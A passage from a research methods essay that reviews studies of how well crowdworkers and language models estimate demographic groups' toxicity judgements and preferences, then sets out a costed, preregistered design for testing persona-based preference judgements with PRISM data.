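However, the Democrats' verdicts may be partly at fault, since they came from as few as six people per comment. If 60% of Democrats find a comment offensive, two panels of seven Democrats would reach the same majority verdict only 59% of the time, so even someone who knew the true figure would often appear to be wrong. The paper doesn't report how well two halves of the same party agreed, which would show how accurate the best predictor could be.

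The results for another 600 comments, which mentioned guns, are even harder to interpret. Almost every kappa was close to zero, including those between the groups' own opinions. Random answers would also produce values near zero. If Democrats and Republicans had taken offence at opposite things, their kappa should have been clearly negative.

### Asking for a percentage

Workers in the offence study had to give one answer for a whole group, which hides disagreement within the group even when workers are well informed. If 60% of Democrats find a comment offensive, every worker who knows this will answer "offensive", and the combined answers will look as if all Democrats are offended.

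Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, asked participants to estimate the percentage of women and of men who would find a comment toxic. They selected 120 online comments, half targeting women and half targeting men, that ranged from friendly to abusive. First, 546 Prolific participants gave their own ratings on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic", with at least 50 women and 50 men rating each comment. The researchers used the share of women who rated a comment toxic or very toxic as the correct answer for women, and did the same for men. Another 258 participants then estimated these shares, first choosing a ten-percentage-point range and then an exact percentage.

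Women and men often reacted alike. For example, 98% of women and 95% of men rated one abusive comment as toxic. They differed more on a comment complaining that people accept male circumcision, with 53% of women and 36% of men rating it as toxic.

When an estimate and a direct answer cost the same, direct answers from the group gave more accurate results at every budget, even when the people making the estimates belonged to the group. If this finding carries over to preference tasks, researchers who recruit a retired nurse would learn more about retired nurses by asking what she prefers than by asking her to guess what the others prefer.

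Workers' estimates varied less than the direct answers but were more biased. They were too low for comments that most people found toxic and too high for harmless ones. People who are unsure tend to answer near the middle of a scale, and when the true figure is close to 0% or 100%, nearly all errors are toward the middle.

Ten outsiders' estimates were more accurate than one group member's answer, so estimates would be the better value if a member's answer cost ten times as much as an outsider's. The researchers assumed this price ratio. In their own study, estimates cost $1.60 for 24 comments, compared with $1.20 for direct ratings.

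Duan and colleagues found two ways to improve the estimates. Outsiders were less biased when they estimated both women's and men's reactions to the same comment, perhaps because the comparison made them think about how the groups differ. Combining outsiders' estimates with one to three direct answers per comment also helped. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the algorithm for this alternated between estimating each worker's errors and recalculating the answers. It corrected estimates for toxic and harmless comments separately, and used the direct answers at one stage.

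This combination gave the best results on small budgets when members cost five or ten times as much as outsiders. Without the direct answers, the algorithm can't detect a mistake that all the workers make. With a large budget, asking only group members was usually still best.

### Why extra workers stop helping

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used the same data to study when group estimates are accurate. They split the error into parts. If $k$ workers estimate the share of a group that would call a comment toxic, and the researcher averages their estimates, the expected squared error is

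$$\text{error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

The bias, $\mu$, is the average difference between the estimates and the true share. The variance, $V$, measures how spread out individual estimates are. The correlation, $\gamma$, measures how much workers in the same batch tend to err in the same direction, beyond the bias that all workers share.

For example, suppose the bias is 0.10 (ten percentage points), the variance is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.25. The last column below is the square root of the total error, which gives the typical size of a mistake.

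| Workers | Squared bias | Correlated error | Individual error | Total | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 22 points |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.0275 | 17 points |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 14 points |

Hiring more workers like the existing ones reduces only the individual error. A stereotype shared by the whole pool of workers adds to the bias, while one shared only within a batch, perhaps because its workers all come from the same region, adds to the correlated error.

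Direct answers from a random sample of the group have no such limit. If a share $p$ of the group would call the comment toxic, the average of $k$ direct answers has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$. When the group is evenly split, averaging five direct answers gives an error of 0.05, the same as one estimate in the example, and averaging thirteen is more accurate than averaging any number of estimates. When 90% of the group agree, five direct answers are enough to be more accurate than any number of estimates.

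In this example, a single estimate is more accurate than a single direct answer unless about 95% of the group agree. In the study by Duan and colleagues, however, a single estimate from a worker was less accurate on average than a single direct answer.

The formula is sound, but the data don't show how much of the workers' error was correlated. Amin and colleagues found that averaging more human estimates soon stopped improving the result, and took this as a sign of correlation. However, they simulated larger groups by drawing independently from the estimates already collected for each comment. Independent draws are uncorrelated, so the error that remained in their simulations must have been bias.

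### Insiders and outsiders

Workers estimated their own gender's reactions more accurately than the other gender's. Amin and colleagues report that error rose sharply when women estimated men's reactions, and less when men estimated women's. They attribute this to two mistakes that outsiders make, which reinforce each other. For example, a man estimating women's reactions to a comment about harassment may not know many of the women who would mind most, and he may also apply his own higher threshold for taking offence.

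When two mistakes shift an estimate in the same direction, the squared error is larger than the sum of their separate squared errors. If each lowers the estimate by 10 percentage points, the combined error is 20 points, and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of 0.02. The gap between insiders and outsiders is consistent with two such mistakes, but a single larger mistake would produce the same gap, and the study could not measure the two separately.

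### Language models as estimators

Amin and colleagues also asked language models the percentage question. For women's reactions, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers. The models also had lower error than individual human estimators for women, men and non-binary people, partly because the models' answers varied less. The human estimators tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic.

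One woman's answer is either yes or no, so as an estimate it implies that 100% or 0% of women would call the comment toxic. A model's estimate of 55% can easily be closer to the true share, even if the model can't predict what any particular woman would say. A closer estimate therefore doesn't mean that the model represents a woman's opinion better than her own answer does.

Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the models' predictions worse. For a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would rate it as toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift", meaning that the model judges whether a comment ought to count as toxic instead of estimating how many people would say it is. Workers who have to justify a persona's choice may make the same mistake, though they didn't test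 this.

Models did worse in studies that asked them to play a person. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested three models and found that the personas didn't match the real demographic groups they simulated. The personas mostly agreed with one another, and the models flagged too much content as harmful with or without a persona. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that demographic personas made models less confident but didn't bring their judgements closer to human ones.

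The different questions may explain part of the contrast. Estimating a percentage requires only a group average, while playing members of the group realistically also requires reproducing how they differ from one another. Researchers who use human workers could likewise ask them to estimate what share of retired nurses would prefer an answer, rather than asking each worker to respond as a typical retired nurse.

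### Telling two groups apart

A worker or model can estimate women's reactions quite accurately just by knowing what people in general find toxic. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether estimators could identify the comments on which two groups disagreed. For each comment, they compared the estimated gap between the groups with the real gap. An estimator who gave both groups the same percentage on each comment would show no ability on this test, however accurate those percentages were.

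For women and men, the correlation between estimated and real gaps was 0.27 when workers judged their own gender and 0.35 when they judged the other one. The best model, a version of GPT-5.1, reached 0.34. These differences are too small to show that any of the three was better than the others. All three correlations are weak, since even the highest means the estimates account for only about 12% of the variation in the real gaps.

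Some of this weakness comes from noise in the measured gaps. About 55 women and 54 men rated each comment. When each group is evenly split in its ratings, the gap between them has a standard error of nearly ten percentage points, so even a perfect estimator could score well below 1.

The comparison between men and non-binary people was less favourable to the models. Workers judging their own group reached a correlation of 0.31, while three models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting, scored between 0.05 and 0.08. With less reasoning, GPT-5.1 did about as well as the workers. This comparison is a more relevant test for persona research than overall accuracy, because a persona is only useful if changing it changes the answer in the right cases.

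Small groups are also harder to measure. Only about 15 non-binary people rated each comment directly, so the standard error of their measured share is about 13 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Some of the error attributed to models or workers may therefore be error in the share they were supposed to match.

Small samples also complicate a test on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. All 16 models became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Amin and colleagues attribute this to sparser training data, but narrower groups also have fewer raters, so their measured shares are less precise. More specific groups aren't always harder to estimate. In another sequence, several models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Generation Z to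 Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education.

### Outsiders' portrayals and members' own words

Percentages don't show whether someone has pictured a group realistically. To examine this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared written answers in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 people on Prolific to cover 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered on the group's behalf. The questions covered life as a member of the group, political issues, and smaller tasks such as explaining whether a comment is toxic.

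The human outsiders' answers often didn't differ significantly from members' answers. The differences were clearest for some groups, such as Black women, and smallest on the toxicity and rewriting tasks. Choosing between two chatbot answers is closer to those tasks than to describing one's life, so outsiders might do better at it than their written portrayals suggest. But the toxicity task used only three comments and compared only racial groups, too little to show that outsiders can replace members.

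The study mainly tested whether language models sound more like members or outsiders. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, wrote answers in character. The researchers measured similarity in six ways, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about what life is like. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. These comparisons overlap heavily because they all use the same human answers.

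In one answer, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and responded to a question about immigration by mentioning that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The prompt had given it one fact about the person, so it used that fact to explain an unrelated opinion. PERSONA's bonus for good reasoning could have encouraged workers to make the same mistake.

Chatbots may have written some of the outsiders' answers. One of the researchers read a sample and judged that AI had probably written eight of the 100 outsider answers about women and six of the 100 about non-binary people. Among members' answers, the figures were zero and two. Wang and colleagues kept the suspect answers in the data. Two of their six measures compared each model's answer with the most similar human one, so even a few AI-written answers could have made models look more like outsiders.

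The models' answers were also less varied than those of real group members. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 typically used only about three of the five ratings. When playing non-binary people, the models often described the same problem, that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more varied accounts, and one reported using both "he" and "they".

### What a group average leaves out

An accurate average can hide this kind of variety. For example, knowing exactly what share of retired nurses prefer a detailed answer about prescriptions doesn't explain why some prefer it and others don't. The reason might be eyesight, recent experience with a medicine, or taste.

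Experience can affect judgements within a group as well as between groups. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about online comments. LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had personally experienced harassment.

Researchers can recruit members of a group as raters instead of relying on outsiders to guess the group's views. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues formed separate pools of American raters based on self-described identity, including an African American pool and an LGBTQ pool. A small pool can still misrepresent a varied group.

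Another reason to ask a group's members directly is that they may have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, even if someone else could accurately predict their average answer. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this right can outweigh a statistical advantage. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where carers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and argued for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wishes for accommodation and less stigma have been neglected.

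## A worked plan for a persona preference study

None of the studies described so far asked crowdworkers to choose between two chatbot answers for a real person and then checked their choices against that person's own. The plan below does this with about 380 workers, for around $3,500.

### Real people as personas

The personas come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built on Prolific in late 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). First, 1,500 people filled in a survey about their background and use of chatbots. They also wrote a few sentences about their values and a few more about how an AI system should behave. Then 1,396 of them talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial.

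Up to four of 21 chatbots answered each opening question. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated chatbot.

PRISM therefore links each person's profile to their reactions to answers they had asked for. PERSONA instead assumed that people prefer an answer rewritten to suit them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. When a chatbot had ordinary instructions to use what it remembered about a participant, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the impersonal one 41.9% of the time.

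### Checking the answer key

PRISM scores are noisy. They bunch at 1, 50 and 100, and a 50 may mean that the participant never moved the slider. Some participants may also have given a bad answer a high score because they wanted to keep talking to a provocative chatbot.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in 2025, and 92% agreed that their 2023 statement about AI behaviour still reflected their preferences. They also talked to four new chatbots, then rated and ranked them. The top-rated chatbot was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. The average rank correlation between ratings and rankings was 0.57, so about 78% of chatbot pairs came out in the same order. Participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so consistency over several days is probably lower.

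Noise in the recorded ratings makes every arm look less accurate and shrinks the differences between arms. If a recorded rating matches the person's usual preference with probability $r$, the difference between two arms is multiplied by $2r-1$. With $r = 0.85$, which fits the repeat rate for strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a true gain of 11.4 percentage points would appear as about 8.

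The plan takes one pair of answers from each of 535 participants and uses these rules to choose them:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use only answers to the opening question | Later answers come from one chatbot and are more alike |
| Take the preference from the scores, not from PRISM's "chosen" label | A random draw settled ties |
| Leave out scores of exactly 50 | The slider may not have moved |
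| Require a gap of at least 30 points | Small gaps are less reliable |
| Keep the two lengths within 10% of each other | Workers could otherwise just pick the longer answer |
| Leave out pairs on which several AI judges all agree | One answer may be better for almost everyone |
| Leave out answers that are outdated or stop mid-sentence | Workers would now judge them differently |

The 30-point rule resembles one in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which compared each person's favourite PRISM answer with answers that scored at least 0.3 lower.

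A worker could score well by choosing the longer answer without reading the profile. PRISM's chatbots had instructions to keep to about 50 words, but their answers averaged 89. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it. At that rate, people would choose an answer with 200 extra characters 71% of the time. Longer answers may also have been better in other ways, but the researcher can remove length as a clue by selecting pairs so that the person preferred the longer answer in exactly half of them.

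These rules may leave fewer than 535 usable participants. The researcher should count them before recruiting anyone and decide in advance which rule to relax first. Relaxing the length limit to 20% would do little harm as long as the balance between longer and shorter favourites remains.

### Three arms

The researcher randomly assigns each worker to one of three arms. Two workers in each arm judge each of the same 535 pairs.

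| Arm | Question above each pair |
|---|---|
| Self | If you had asked this question, which answer would you rather receive? |
| Persona | The person in the profile asked this question and rated both answers. Which answer did this person rate higher? |
| Common choice | Imagine that 100 adults from different countries rated both answers. Which answer would more of them rate higher? |

In every arm, an answer counts as correct if it matches the PRISM participant's own preference. Workers in the self arm give their own preferences, so their score measures how often a stranger's taste happens to match the participant's. The common-choice arm measures how often workers match the participant by guessing what most people like.

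The persona arm has to beat both. Suppose it scores 63%. That figure could mean several things, depending on the other arms:

| Self | Common choice | Persona | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 63% | Workers learned something from the profile |
| 55% | 63% | 63% | Workers could have ignored the profile and guessed the popular answer |
| 63% | 55% | 63% | Workers could have given their own preference |

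The second row is a real possibility. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested AI models on PRISM pairs that had divided AI judges. Judges given the participant's demographic details were right 54% to 55% of the time, compared with 52% to 54% without them. Reward models trained on PRISM choices without any profiles were right 62% to 64% of the time, so learning what PRISM participants generally like helped more than having demographic details about the person who asked the question.

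With the participant's demographics and both written statements, GPT-4o's rankings in *PRISM-X* matched the participant's order on about 61% of pairs, somewhat better than chance. The study didn't test GPT-4o without a profile, so we can't tell how much the profile helped.

The common-choice arm is an imperfect control because it removes the profile but also changes the target from one person to a crowd. In a fourth arm, workers could predict the person's rating from the question alone. This would isolate the profile's effect and add about $1,180 to the cost.

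### What workers read

Workers in all three arms start with the same text:

> You will see 12 questions that people asked AI chatbots in 2023, each with two answers. Please read both answers in full before you choose. The answers may contain mistakes. Please don't copy anything from this study into a chatbot or search engine. We will pay everyone who finishes, and we won't reject your work because of the answers you choose.

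The persona arm adds a short paragraph:

> The profiles describe real people. Please don't try to find out who they are. Use anything in the profile that helps, and set your own preference aside. Sometimes the profile won't help, and that's fine. Make your best guess.

This asks for a prediction throughout, unlike PERSONA's mixture of impersonating and predicting. It also leaves out PERSONA's bonus for good reasoning.

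Here is an invented profile in the format workers would see:

| | |
|---|---|
| Age | 65 or over |
| Gender | Woman |
| Work | Retired |
| Lives in | North America |
| Uses AI chatbots | About once a month |
| What matters to her | "I was a nurse for forty years and I still can't stand being talked down to. Family first. Tell people the truth, even when it's awkward." |
| What she wants from AI | "Give me the facts and tell me where they come from. I don't need a machine to be my friend." |

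PRISM records employment status but not occupation, so workers would know she had been a nurse only because she mentioned it. The two statements average about 45 words each in the real data.

The last line would give the answer away if the persona were invented. Here, the correct answer is what the person actually rated higher, and people don't always follow their own stated principles. In PRISM, the qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. *Drift* (2025) also warns that a PRISM profile may not match the preferences behind the ratings. Including the statement gives workers a fair chance and makes it harder to blame a poor result on a thin profile.

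PRISM participants agreed to the public release of their data with identifying details removed, and the dataset's terms forbid attempts to identify them. The researcher should still use broad regions instead of countries, and check the written statements for names or unusual details. The terms also limit the chatbot answers to non-commercial use, so a company might need a different source.

### The response scale and practice items

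Workers choose from four buttons: "A, fairly confident", "A, only just", "B, only just" and "B, fairly confident". There is no tie, because the pairs include only clear preferences. After each choice, workers in the persona arm say what they mainly based it on:

- Something in the profile
- The answers themselves
- The profile does not say, so I guessed

Workers who select the last option still choose one item from the pair. If they could skip hard pairs in the persona arm but not in the others, the persona arm would look more accurate just because its answers came from easier pairs. The other arms get a similar option, "No clear reason, so I guessed".

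Workers will probably need this option often. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had three people judge whether facts about a user were relevant to a question, across 3,973 combinations. The three people marked about 20% as relevant, while AI judges marked 40% to 60%. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (2026), an AI model predicted preferences from two kinds of profile, and 87.2% of the predictions were the same with either kind.

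The profile can't raise overall accuracy much unless it helps with enough of the pairs. If it raised accuracy from 55% to 80% on the pairs where it was relevant and had no effect on the rest, it would have to be relevant to about a third of the pairs for overall accuracy to reach 63%.

Workers start with two practice items. One includes an answer to a different question, which shows workers that they need to read both answers. The other introduces the "profile does not say" option with a question about removing a wine stain. Neither item shows a type of person preferring a type of answer, because workers might copy the pattern.

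### Checks on the workers

Each worker judges ten real pairs and two extra ones. One extra pair includes an answer to the wrong question. The other repeats an earlier pair with the sides reversed, to show how often workers in each arm contradict themselves.

A pair of identical answers would be a less useful check, because a worker who has to choose A or B can't get it wrong. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* could use identical pairs because its annotators were rating similarity. They gave these pairs the highest score in 46 of 48 checks.

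The plan excludes workers who choose the answer to the wrong question, spend under 15 seconds on more than half of their pairs, or trigger the platform's automated checks for AI use. Two average PRISM answers contain about 178 words, so reading both in 15 seconds would mean reading over 700 words a minute. Everyone who finishes still gets paid.

The same exclusion rules apply in every arm, but they could remove different kinds of people from different arms, so the researcher also reports the results with nobody excluded.

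### How many judgements

Suppose accuracy is 55% in one arm and 63% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.55(0.45)+0.63(0.37)\,]}{(0.63-0.55)^2} \approx 590$$

independent judgements. Ten judgements from one worker aren't independent, though, since some workers are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one worker's results are. If each worker judges $m$ pairs, the sample has to grow by a factor of

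$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 9(0.05) = 1.45$$

That makes about 855 judgements per arm, or 86 workers. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. If it were 0.10, the study would need about 1,120 judgements per arm.

Ten pairs per worker is close to the cheapest number. Practice and the two extra pairs cost $2.00 per worker, however many real pairs the worker judges, and each real pair costs $0.50. The number that gives the most information for the money is

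$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2.00}{0.50}\times\frac{1-0.05}{0.05}} \approx 9$$

The figure of 855 covers only one comparison, but the persona arm has to beat two other arms. If both of those are at 55%, the chance of detecting both differences is only about 69%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,070 judgements per arm, from 107 workers, which is why there are 535 pairs with two judgements each.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements (15.5%) for failed checks and other problems. A similar loss here would mean recruiting about 126 workers per arm. Replacements would judge the same pairs as the workers they replaced.

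### What it costs

At two minutes per pair and $15 an hour, a judgement costs $0.50. Twelve pairs take 24 minutes, and instructions and practice take another four, so each worker earns $7.00. The last row adds Prolific's academic fee, which is a third of worker pay.

| | One comparison | Both comparisons | Both, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers per arm | 86 | 107 | 126 |
| Workers in total | 258 | 321 | 378 |
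| Workers' pay | $1,806 | $2,247 | $2,646 |
| Total with fee | $2,408 | $2,996 | $3,528 |

Workers in the persona arm have more to read, so a small pilot should check the two-minute estimate. If they need longer, everyone's pay should rise, since different pay could attract or keep different people in each arm.

OpenAI paid similar rates for a larger study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether ChatGPT's answers changed in harmful ways with the user's name. Prolific workers compared pairs of answers, mostly to say whether either showed a harmful stereotype. They received $1.15 for reading the instructions and $0.50 per judgement, and platform fees added about 43%. In total, 454 workers made 13,000 judgements. If each worker received the $1.15 once, the study cost about $10,000, or $0.77 per judgement.

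The persona study costs about $1.10 per usable judgement. It spends more than OpenAI's study on practice, checks and replacements, and spreads those costs over ten pairs per worker, while the median worker there made 31 judgements. Eloundou and colleagues collected 40 or 50 judgements on each of about 300 pairs because they wanted a precise average for each pair. A persona study needs predictions about many different people, and gains little from asking 40 workers about the same person.

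### The analysis, fixed in advance

Before recruiting, the researcher posts the pairs, instructions, exclusion rules and analysis code on a public registry that records the date. The main results are two differences in accuracy: persona minus self, and persona minus common choice. The analysis includes all choices, even those marked "profile does not say".

The uncertainty comes from both the workers and the pairs. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models choose as a described character would, accounts for both by drawing random samples of annotators and items with replacement and recalculating the result 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those results gives the interval. In its human baseline, people picked the character's response 80.8% of the time, with an interval of 74.8% to 86.3%. The answer key came from AI models, though, so the high score isn't evidence that people can predict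 real individuals.

With 1,070 judgements per arm, the interval around each difference should extend about five percentage points either way. The researcher commits to these readings:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Both intervals are entirely above zero | Roleplay added something |
| Either interval is entirely below eight points | Roleplay failed to add the gain the study was looking for |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

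If the persona arm beat the common-choice arm by two points, the result would therefore count as a failure, because the interval would run from about −3 to 7. A four-point lead would be inconclusive unless the other comparison had already failed. A failed result would still be a failure even if agreement between workers was high.

Agreement between workers helps explain a failure. If workers in the persona arm are right 55% of the time and make independent errors, two of them should both be wrong on about 20% of pairs. If they agree on 75% of pairs with the same accuracy, they must both be wrong on 32.5%, or about 174 of the 535. If workers in the common-choice arm mostly got those 174 pairs right, the profiles probably led the persona arm to the wrong answer, as a shared stereotype would.
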